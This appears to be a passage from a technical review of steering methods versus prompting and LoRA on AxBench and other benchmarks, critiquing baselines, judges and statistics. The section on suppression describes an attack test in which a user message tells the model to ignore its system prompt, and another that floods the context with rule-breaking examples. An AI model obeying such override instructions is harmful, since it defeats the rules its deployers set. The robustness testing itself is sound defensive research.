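| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
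| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The Gemma-3 columns use 100 concepts, extended data and responses of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so their scores are not comparable with those in the Gemma-2 columns. Within each column, prompting scores highest for every model except the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, where LoRA trained with RePS exceeds the copied prompting score by 0.10 and 0.06. Under the assumptions used earlier for AxBench's margins, only the 0.10 lead is clearly larger than chance could produce.

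Much of the improvement over AxBench appears without preference training. AxBench's supervised steering vector averaged 0.026, while the ordinary vector here, also learned by gradient descent, averages 0.65 on the same four sets of concepts. This is probably because Wu, Yu and colleagues drew a random steering strength at each training step, so their vector, unlike AxBench's, learned to work at the strengths used in testing. Preference training adds another 0.07 on average, but only 0.01 and 0.04 on the Gemma-3 models. Each score is based on 500 test responses and has a margin of error of about ±0.11.

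LoRA had a larger tuning budget here than in AxBench, and its strength was adjustable, like that of the vectors. With ordinary training, its average rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on the 2B model but fell slightly on the 9B model, from 0.59 to 0.56. Insufficient tuning of the strength therefore does not explain why LoRA does worse on the larger model. The placement of the adapters may still be a cause, since they covered only four layers, at rank 4.

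On Gemma-3, LoRA scores almost 0.3 lower than a single vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search might raise the scores of LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT's collapse may have a simpler cause, since it edits only the prompt tokens and the responses were up to six times longer than before. The effect of its edits could fade over a longer response, as *ReFT* suggested for long chains of reasoning. The Gemma-3 results are reasonable evidence about vectors and prompts, but they don't show that a vector beats a well-placed LoRA.

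### Turning an instruction into an intervention

HyperSteer, which Sun, Baskaran and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a second network that, according to Heyman and Vandeputte, reads the user's prompt and a steering instruction and predicts an edit to the main model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte list its AxBench scores at layer 20 as 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B, next to copied prompting scores of 0.731 and 1.075. Both leads are far smaller than the margin of error, so HyperSteer and prompting are best treated as tied.

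HyperSteer receives nearly the same input as a prompted model, so its second network can fit the edit to each question, as a prompted model does in its own computation. This makes its tie with prompting less surprising. The second network also has its own parameters, and whether to count them depends, as with an SAE dictionary, on how many concepts it will serve.

Heyman and Vandeputte use the prompt more directly, as an example for steering to imitate. They run the model twice over a response it wrote under a steering prompt, once with the prompt and once without. The difference in activations at each token measures the prompt's effect there. For sycophancy prompts, this difference was large at sentence boundaries and where the response could have gone another way, and small elsewhere. Ordinary steering instead applies a vector with the same strength at every token.

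Their replacement learns how hard to push from the activation itself:

h → h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

The vector z is the steering direction, w and b determine its strength at each token, and the constant α scales the whole intervention. Training either minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and the prompted ones or makes the prompted response more probable. The version that acts at every layer has about 300,000 trained parameters on Gemma-2-9B.

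Heyman and Vandeputte reran prompting on AxBench rather than relying only on copied scores, and got 0.720 and 1.054, close to the original scores. The table breaks the scores down by the judge's three ratings. Both interventions act at every layer and were trained to match the activations that prompting produces.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
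| 2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| 2B, fixed strength | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 | 0.783 |
| 2B, strength set per token | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 9B, fixed strength | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 | 1.053 |
| 9B, strength set per token | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

Steered outputs express the concept more strongly than prompted ones but answer the question less well. On the 2B model, steering's overall lead of 0.15 is probably real, though relevance drops by a third of a point. On the 9B model, the lead is 0.07, about the size of the unpaired margin of error. Even fixed vectors match prompting on the 9B model if they are applied at every layer and trained on the activations the prompt produces. The LoRA scores in this comparison, 0.641 and 0.602, come from AxBench.

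### What it means to learn from the prompt

When an intervention is trained to imitate a prompt, comparing it with prompting measures how well it can copy and then adjust an existing prompt. The comparison can't show that steering works where prompting fails, because the training responses have to be produced some other way. The prompted model wrote the responses for personas and formatting. For AxBench, a stronger model wrote them, and the intervention learned the activations that the prompt produced on that text.

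An intervention trained on a prompted model's responses can still outperform prompting. In the persona experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte discarded training responses in which a judge found too little of the trait or too little coherence, so the intervention learned only from cases where the prompt had worked. The prompting baseline's failures were not filtered out. They could also adjust the intervention's strength afterwards, but they had only one version of the prompt. A fairer comparison would use the best of several prompts, chosen with the same judge on separate questions. On AxBench, choosing the prompt this way might raise prompting's score by more than the 0.07 by which it trails on the 9B model.

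The other missing baseline is a LoRA trained on the same filtered responses. It would show whether the gain comes from editing activations or from training only on responses where the prompt worked. The training data isn't specific to steering, since finetuning could use the same responses and even the same target activations.

An intervention that imitates a prompt is useful even when it only matches prompting, because it adds no tokens to the input and can follow the prompt very closely. On sycophancy with Llama-3.2-3B, its activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to those of the teacher prompt than the activations from a paraphrase of that prompt were.

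The approach has limits with complicated instructions. Matching the prompt's activations worked poorly for several types of formatting instruction in IFEval, and training on the response itself usually did better. Adding a variable strength raised the accuracy of a single-layer intervention on Phi-3-mini from 11.6% to 62.8%, compared with 72.5% for prompting. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions that need a detail such as a number of sections, the all-layer version beat prompting on three of four models.

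| Formatting without extra details | Prompting | All-layer intervention | Coherence, prompting → intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.5 → 81.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.8% | 77.6% | 86.1 → 89.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.4% | 68.7% | 79.4 → 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.4% | 78.1% | 93.9 → 82.6 |

This is among the better evidence for steering, because a script checks the answers and the experimenters fixed the strength at 1 instead of tuning it. The three wins did not come with lower coherence. On Mistral-7B, fixed vectors at every layer scored even higher, at 76.6%, though their coherence was only 77.7. But all these interventions learned from successful examples of each instruction type, while the prompt contained only the instruction.

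### Removing accidental differences from a vector

Xenos and colleagues try to improve the vector without any training. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), filters accidental differences in subject, length and writing style out of a difference between averages. It has four steps:

1. Compute the average activation for the target concept and for many other concepts.
2. Subtract the mean of all these averages from the target's average. This gives the unfiltered direction.
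3. Find the few directions along which the target's activations spread widely and those of the other concepts do not.
4. Keep only the part of the unfiltered direction that lies along them, and add the result to the activations at one layer.

For step 3, let S be the average of xxᵀ over the target's activations, where x is an activation minus the overall mean. S̄ is the same quantity averaged over the other concepts. The method keeps the k leading eigenvectors of

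S − rS̄

where a larger r removes more of what the concepts share. This requires labelled examples of other concepts as well as the target, but five to ten others gave most of the benefit.

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the filter removes accidental differences by building training sets for ten AxBench concepts, with about 90% of the examples in each set coming from one group of topics. The skew cut the unfiltered direction's score from 0.565 to 0.306. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data without using topic labels, only 12% below its score on balanced data. On ordinary AxBench data, filtering a plain difference-of-means vector raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36.

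This fits the suspicion that DiffMean's vectors in AxBench included the difference between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's. Comparing a concept's examples mainly with examples of other concepts written by the same model should cancel much of that difference. DiffMean's low score in AxBench therefore probably understates what a simple vector can do.

CCS scored 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.86 on Qwen3-8B and 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, which is 0.28 to 0.32 higher than the strongest older activation method. Prompting scored 0.97, 1.05 and 1.03 on the same models. These scores come from 50 concepts and a Qwen judge, so they aren't comparable with the AxBench scores above. Prompting's lead is more secure than the scores suggest because the setup favored steering. Xenos and colleagues chose each steering strength by its score on the evaluation prompts, and they tried only one prompt for the prompting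 baseline.

### The prompts for truthfulness, personality and emotion

In the same paper, CCS outperforms prompting on all three models on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion. The personality test, BIG5, measures five traits, such as extraversion. In the emotion test, the model writes stories about everyday activities that express one of seven emotions. CCS leads by about 20 points on truthfulness for Llama and Gemma, and by about 13 points on emotion for Qwen and Gemma. On personality, it leads by 12 points for Gemma and 8 for Llama, but only 0.5 for Qwen.

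The paper gives one example of its prompt template, "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." It does not describe separate wording for the personality and truthfulness tasks, or any tuning. The template suits AxBench, where the model has to bring in a topic. It is a poor way to ask for a personality trait, since a model told to incorporate extraversion may discuss extraversion instead of writing like an outgoing person. It is even less suited to truthfulness, where a better prompt would tell the model to answer directly and correct any popular myth behind the question.

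One published example suggests that some of the gain in the truthfulness score may come from the model being more willing to answer. When asked who really collects baby teeth from under a pillow, unmodified Qwen answered that it had no comment, which the scorers counted as true but uninformative. With CCS, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth. An instruction to answer every question might fix the same problem. Publishing the truthfulness and informativeness percentages separately would show how much of the gain came from this willingness.

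For personality and emotion, the result also depends on a quality threshold. Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect for which fluency and task relevance both exceed 85 out of 100. They also tested other thresholds, and they give each method's average improvement over the unmodified models. Prompting's published scores allow the same calculation.

| Average improvement over the unmodified model | Personality | Emotion |
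|---|---|---|
| CCS, threshold 85 | 29% | 321% |
| CCS, threshold 90 | 17% | 276% |
| Prompting, published scores | 18% | 273% |

At the stricter threshold, CCS's lead over prompting disappears on personality and nearly disappears on emotion, assuming the prompted responses pass that threshold. This assumption is plausible because prompted text is usually fluent, but the paper does not test it. CCS therefore does about as well as a generic, untuned prompt if the user requires high quality, and better if the user accepts somewhat lower quality.

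The human ratings support the ranking of steering methods, but they do not compare steering with prompting. The 23 raters judged responses on AxBench topics from CCS, three older steering methods and the unmodified model. CCS scored 1.01 from both the people and the judge, and the raters preferred it to each alternative on 58% to 67% of instructions. They saw no responses from a prompted model or from the three tasks where steering beat prompting.

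Agreement on individual responses was weaker. The correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.55 for both concept and relevance but only 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the responses full marks for fluency, while the judge gave most of them the middle mark. A single person rated 202 of the 296 responses, so some of the disagreement is noise. Adding prompted responses to the same study would have taken little extra work and would have checked the comparison that matters most to users.

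Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests used more suitable prompts, with five machine-written instructions for each trait. They also tuned their method on two traits, apathetic and humorous, that were not in the final test. With this fairer design, their method led prompting by only about one point on two of the three models, which means little with 20 evaluation questions per trait. The tests also covered producing undesirable traits, not removing them. For removing sycophancy, Bohacek and colleagues found only a tie between prompting and SAE steering.

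### Keeping a concept out when the user asks for it

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppression on AxBench topics by rewriting the user's instructions to call for the concept, then trying to keep it out of the response. They reversed the concept rating, so a response without the concept was rated 2. A prompt written by GPT-4o-mini beat the steering vector on all four models, scoring 1.30 against 1.04 on Gemma-3 12B and 1.26 against 1.03 on the 27B model.

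The ranking changed when the researchers tested 20 formatting rules with an added user instruction to ignore the system prompt.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| RePS vector, earlier or only layer | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |
| RePS vector, later layer | 0.557 | 0.518 | – | – |

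Prompting failed more often on the larger models, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The attack threatens the prompt much more directly than the vector, which has no text to override. At the earlier layer, or the only layer where just one was tested, the vector scored higher than the prompt on every model. Its lead on the two Gemma-3 models is large enough to take seriously even with only 20 rules. At the later layer, the vector scored below the prompt on both Gemma-2 models, an exception to the paper's claim that steering was more robust across all models.

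In this attack, putting the prompt after the user's message lowered the score further on the three larger models. A second attack filled the context with examples of broken rules. There, on Gemma-3 12B, a prompt after the message did about as well as the vector, and one before it did much worse. Instructions after the message sometimes leaked into the response, though. A stronger baseline would put the rule in both places and warn the model that users may try to cancel it. Even so, this is the clearest case in these papers where steering offers something an ordinary prompt lacks.

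### Where the gap has closed

The scores in each row below come from one test. The rows use different judges, concepts or scales, so scores cannot be compared from one row to another. The steering column lists the best representation intervention in each comparison, excluding LoRA. Brackets in that column show another method discussed above.

| Task and model | Best steering method | Prompting | LoRA | Quality of the baselines |
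|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench topics, Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | LoReFT, 0.764 (filtered SAE features: 0.470) | 1.072 | 0.580 | Both copied, like LoReFT's score; SAE average appears to cover fewer concepts |
| AxBench topics, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Prompt imitation, 1.120 (HyperSteer: 1.091) | 1.054 (copied: 1.075) | 0.602 | Prompt rerun but not tuned; LoRA copied |
| AxBench topics, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Prompt imitation, 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.641 | Same |
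| 100 AxBench topics, Gemma-3 27B | RePS vector, 1.269 | 1.547 | 0.982 | New prompts; LoRA tuned, but on four layers only |
| 50 AxBench topics, Qwen3-8B | CCS, about 0.86 | 1.05 | – | One-line template |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | CCS, 80.3 | 58.7 | – | Same template, poorly suited to the task |
| Personality, Qwen3-8B | CCS, 86.3 | 85.8 | – | Same |
| Emotion, Gemma-2-9B | CCS, 89.4 | 76.7 | – | Same |
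| Three personas, Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt imitation, 83.9 | 71.6 | – | Five instructions per trait, not tuned |
| Formatting without extra details, Mistral-7B | Fixed vectors at every layer, 76.6% (strength set per token: 68.7%) | 63.4% | – | Test instructions, no examples |
| Suppression under attack, Gemma-3 12B | RePS vector, 0.870 | 0.427 | – | Prompt in one place, no warning about attacks |

On AxBench topics, steering methods have caught up with a single untuned prompt on Gemma-2-2B, where LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS also scored above the copied prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, they have caught up at layer 20, but only if they receive the instruction as input or learn from a prompt's activations. Vectors built without a prompt as teacher still trail prompting on that model, though by less than in AxBench. On the Gemma-3 models, prompting still leads RePS by about a quarter of a point, and the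 prompt-imitation study did not include those models.

For personas and simple formatting, steering now performs about as well as an ordinary prompt, and clearly better on some models. Its leads on truthfulness, personality and emotion are less certain because the prompts were so weak. No comparison in the table selects its prompt from several candidates using held-out questions. None includes a LoRA with adapters on all linear layers either, so the claim that steering beats LoRA has even less support than the claim that it matches prompting.

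## A worked check: the claim that SAE features match LoRA

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported that SAE features can steer Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA in AxBench. In AxBench, SAE features scored 0.191 and 0.140 on that model and LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580, so matching LoRA would require a three- to fourfold improvement. The features did improve a great deal, but Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA scores from AxBench instead of training a LoRA on the concepts they used to test the features, so they have not shown that the two methods perform equally well.

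### From a forum tag to a steering feature

AxBench started with a feature and used its machine-written description as the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen start with text that people have already labelled. Users of the Stack Exchange forums attach tags such as "baseball" to their posts. The researchers took posts and comments from eleven forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and looked for SAE features that are active on posts with a given tag. Their pipeline has five steps:

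1. Compute the share of tokens in each post on which each feature is active.
2. Use the feature as a detector that flags a post when this share exceeds a threshold. Try 19 thresholds, from 5% to 95%.
3. Score how well the flags match each tag, using a calibrated F1, and keep the threshold with the highest score.
4. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001. This is the measure that Arad and colleagues use to predict whether a feature can steer.
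5. Keep the 50 feature-tag pairs with the best match.

The SAE at each layer has about 131,000 features, so a list of 50 pairs covers fewer than one feature in 2,500.

Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, which makes scores for rare and common tags hard to compare. The calibrated version gives every tag the same assumed frequency, π₀. If a feature flags a share t of the posts with the tag and a share u of the posts without it, its score is

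2t / (1 + t + u(1 − π₀)/π₀)

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which multiplies u by 999. At this setting, a feature that flags 60% of the posts about baseball and 0.1% of the other posts scores 0.46, while one that flags the same 60% but 1% of the other posts scores 0.10. With π₀ at one half, both would score 0.75. The low setting therefore favours features that are almost never active without the tag.

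They suggest that this works because users often leave secondary topics out of their tags. A post tagged "PhD" may mention Europe once, and a feature for Europe would correctly activate on it. A heavy penalty for flagging such posts raises the threshold, so the detector flags only posts that dwell on the topic. The minimum of 50 posts was set because, in a simulation, the calibrated F1 varied wildly when a tag had fewer than about 40 examples.

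To steer with a feature, they clamp it to a chosen value α at every token, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The terms that clamping leaves unchanged cancel, which leaves

h → h + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's current activation and d its decoder direction. At tokens where the feature is inactive, clamping is the same as adding αd. AxBench's main SAE test added a fixed amount at every token, so the two methods differ only at tokens where the feature is already active. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an experiment with SAE features for the Eiffel Tower, found that clamping brought in the concept more often without harming fluency, whereas AxBench had found no such advantage on Gemma.

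### What the features scored

For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen drew 20 AlpacaEval instructions and generated a response to each at 20 strengths, from 100 to 575. An LLM judge scored the responses on AxBench's three ratings. The table shows four of their published examples.

| Tag and layer | Request | Steered response | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, layer 17 | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a reminder to drink responsibly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
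| Poster, layer 32 | Review of a symphony concert | A review praising the "orchestral posters" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| China, layer 32 | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ornithology, layer 17 | The history of Walt Disney | A life of Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LoRA averaged about 0.6 in AxBench. A method could match that even if half its responses scored zero, as long as the rest scored 1.2. Matching LoRA is therefore a modest standard, well below prompting's 1.07.

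Jørgensen and Hansen plot an average for each forum and layer, with bootstrap confidence intervals, and describe the results in words. In several forums, the features roughly matched the copied LoRA score. Prompting, which they reran on the same pairs and instructions, still scored higher. On the concept rating alone, the features had mostly caught up with prompting, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score probably comes from less relevant or fluent answers.

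Under the assumptions used earlier for AxBench's margins, a forum's average over 50 pairs with 20 responses each has a margin of about ±0.14. If all eleven forums had the same true score, the best of them would still score about 0.11 above the average by chance. "On par in several forums" is therefore weaker evidence than a matching average over all eleven, which would have a margin of about ±0.04 if each forum contributed 50 independent pairs.

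### The LoRA score comes from a different test

The comparison with LoRA sets scores from two experiments side by side.

| | LoRA in AxBench | SAE features in Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 machine-written descriptions per setting | Up to 50 feature-tag pairs per forum |
| Choice of concepts | Drawn before training | The best matches between features and tags |
| Layers edited | 12, 20, 31 and 39 | 17 or 32 |
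| Instructions scored | 5 per concept | 20 per pair, in rotation |
| Strength | Fixed | Chosen from 20 values for each pair |
| Judge | Probably GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o in the method section, GPT-4o-mini in the discussion |

The difference in concepts matters most. AxBench's descriptions can be long and vague, while a Stack Exchange tag is usually a word or two. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier. LoRA would probably score higher on the tags too, because a language model writes its training examples from the description and the judge reads the same description, so a clearer concept should improve both the examples and the ratings. LoRA might gain less than prompting if its main problem is damaged fluency, but measuring that would require a new run.

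The layers matter less. AxBench lists the same four layers for LoRA in both of its settings on this model, so its two LoRA scores are not separate results for layer 20 and layer 31. The layer could matter a good deal for the SAE features, but a user could choose the better one.

The judge is harder to assess because Jørgensen and Hansen name two different models as the judge. If GPT-4o did the rating, the SAE scores and the copied LoRA scores come from different judges. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate responses. The students generally gave higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some ratings, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method.

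They also publish four examples in which the judge missed the concept. One response, steered with a feature labelled "training", drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" and got 0 for the concept. Another, for "cavalry", explained that "the chicken is ready to eat" might mean that a horse is hungry, and also got 0. Of the four, only the cavalry response would get a higher overall score if the concept rating were corrected, rising from 0 to at least 1.0, because the other three also got 0 for fluency or relevance. The biography of Disney as a bird would also rise from 0 to at least 1.0. Errors like these lower the SAE scores, so a better judge could raise them.

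### Which concepts count towards the average

AxBench required LoRA to learn every assigned concept, including vague ones. The pipeline instead drops any tag that no feature matches well, so the 50 pairs measure how well the best-matched features steer. They don't measure how often the dictionary has a usable feature for a particular behaviour, which someone who wants to steer that behaviour needs to know.

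Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen switched off the output-score filter, the most obvious possible source of unfairness because it removes features that are unlikely to steer. The ranking by calibrated F1 and the minimum of 50 posts affect the selection more. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that the minimum may favour popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned as features. Popular topics are probably also easier for LoRA, but LoRA's copied score does not reflect that.

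### The strength of each feature

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, and they present their own choice of a strength for each pair as a change. But Wu and colleagues report in AxBench that they chose the steering factor separately for each concept, and their account is the better authority on their own method. Even a single shared factor would have given each feature a different strength, because AxBench multiplies the factor by the largest activation measured for that feature.

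This matters because a reader who accepts the newer account might credit much of the improvement to tuning each feature separately, which AxBench had already done. Jørgensen and Hansen actually make a smaller change. They split the 20 instructions into four groups, choose the strength on 15 instructions and score it on the other five, rotating until every group has been the test set. They average the results over ten different splits. Choosing on 15 instructions is more reliable than choosing on AxBench's five, which can raise the true performance of the chosen strength. The gain may be large if useful strengths lie in a narrow range, as *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports.

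The procedure chooses the best of 20 strengths on one set of instructions and scores it on different ones, so the choice does not inflate the score. The ten repeats reuse the same 400 responses for each pair, so they make the score depend less on any particular split but add no new evidence.

LoRA had no such search in AxBench. This probably lowered its scores very little, since Wu, Yu and colleagues later tried an adjustable strength for LoRA on this model and its scores did not rise.

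Prompting had no search at all and still won. Jørgensen and Hansen concede that their features are "not fully competitive with prompting".

### Tuning the pipeline itself

Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted two pipeline settings, π₀ and the minimum number of posts, by hand over a few rounds, looking at the concept ratings each time. They used layer 32 and seven forums for this (academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports), so the layer-32 scores for those forums are partly scores on tuning data. They kept layer 17 and the other four forums (chemistry, computer science, cooking and politics) out of the tuning, so the cleanest test is those four forums at layer 17.

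The settings made a large difference. Ordinary F1 gave poor results at first but later worked about as well as could be hoped. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect it improved because they had raised the minimum from 20 posts to 50. If so, a simple rule about rare tags may matter more than the calibration the paper introduces.

The result also depends on the model. The pipeline did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well when it used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The cause could be the SAEs, the range of steering strengths or the model itself. For now, the evidence that SAE features are competitive comes only from Gemma-2-9B.

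The methods also differ in what they require. Each tag needs at least 50 labelled posts, compared with the 72 positive examples that AxBench gave LoRA, so the SAE features no longer have the advantage of needing no labels. Christopher Potts, an AxBench co-author, argues that supervision tends to creep into SAE research even though researchers promote SAEs as unsupervised. He makes this point in *Methodological disaster zone*, the annotated lyrics of a song he wrote about the dispute in June 2026, where he also estimates that reproducing the training computation for the whole GemmaScope collection would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. Someone who downloads a finished SAE avoids the cost of training, but anyone working with a model that has none would have to train one, while LoRA needs only the model and a few dozen examples.

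### What survives

The evidence that AxBench understated SAE features is good. Jørgensen and Hansen ran the new test on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions. The results largely matched AxBench's low scores, so clamping and the more careful choice of strength do not explain the improvement. The new SAEs were also sparser, with about ten features active per token, but denser ones steered about as well.

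Wu and colleagues had suggested that poor descriptions lowered their SAE scores. The new results support this, but at least part of the gain comes from choosing better features, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both had Neuronpedia descriptions. The comparison can't fully separate the two causes, because features that match a popular tag may also tend to have accurate descriptions.

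The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". A score near 0.6 is well above AxBench's DiffMean scores of 0.322 and 0.158 on this model, but those scores were also measured on different concepts. Running DiffMean on the tagged posts would take almost no extra computation and would show whether the SAE adds anything once labelled data are available.

None of this shows that SAE features match LoRA. They may match a LoRA trained on the same tags, or LoRA may improve, as prompting did, and stay well ahead.

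Readers can resolve some of these doubts without training anything. Jørgensen and Hansen link to their code and say the repository includes every generated response as CSV files. From these, a reader could calculate the average for each forum, count the different tags in the 50 pairs, and rescore a sample with another judge. The evaluation script should also show whether the judge was GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Readers can settle the disagreement about the steering factor by checking AxBench's released code.

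### The run that would settle it

A direct test would fix the list of tags before anyone looks at the features. The experimenter would draw tags at random from the four held-out forums, adding new forums if those run short. For each tag, the pipeline would supply its best feature, even if the match is poor, and every tag would count in the average. Comparing this average with one over only the tags that pass the pipeline's filters would show how much the selection affects the result.

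LoRA is trained on examples for the same tags, written as in AxBench, and all methods use the same 20 instructions and one named judge. Two LoRA configurations are worth tuning: AxBench's original placement and adapters on all linear layers. With five learning rates and ten tags set aside for tuning, this takes 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 training runs. The experimenter then trains the better configuration on each test tag with three seeds and chooses its strength by the same rotation as for the features. Because LoRA does not depend on the SAE's layer, the same LoRA scores can be used for the comparisons at layers 17 and 32.

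The number of test tags needed depends on how close the two methods' scores must be to count as equal. The estimates below are for an 80% chance of demonstrating parity if the true scores are equal. They use the earlier assumptions about individual responses and also assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' averages on the same tag.

| Largest gap that counts as parity | Test tags | LoRA runs for testing | Total with tuning |
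|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 220 | 660 | 760 |

Extending the learning-rate range by two values for each configuration would add 40 runs. Each run trains on only 72 examples, so even 800 runs are a small job compared with finetuning on a normal dataset. Generating and judging the responses may well take more compute than the training.

The features have no training seed, but the experimenter can repeat the matching on three different samples of posts. For prompting, the experimenter should try several candidate prompts and use the ten tuning tags to choose among them.

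### A checklist for the next paper

| Question | Answer for Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers train the LoRA baseline themselves? | No. They copied its scores from AxBench. |
| Did every method face the same concepts and test items? | SAE features and prompting did. LoRA did not. |
| Did LoRA get a wide learning-rate sweep and adapters on all linear layers? | No. AxBench tried a narrow range and adapted only attention output matrices. |
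| Did prompting get as much tuning as the intervention? | No. It had one prompt per tag against 20 strengths per feature, and still won. |
| Does the average include concepts that the method could not handle? | No. It covers the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum. |
| Did the researchers choose settings and report scores on separate data? | Yes for the strengths. For the pipeline's own settings, only at layer 17 and in four forums. |
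| Did one clearly identified judge score every method? | No. The paper names two judges, and the LoRA scores come from an earlier experiment. |
| Do the error margins cover both sides of the comparison? | No. The SAE averages have bootstrap intervals, but AxBench gave none for LoRA. |
| Does the result hold on a second model? | No. The features did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well. |
| Does the description of earlier work match that work? | Not on the steering factor, which AxBench chose separately for each concept. |
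| Can readers rescore the outputs? | Yes, if the repository contains every response, as the paper states. |
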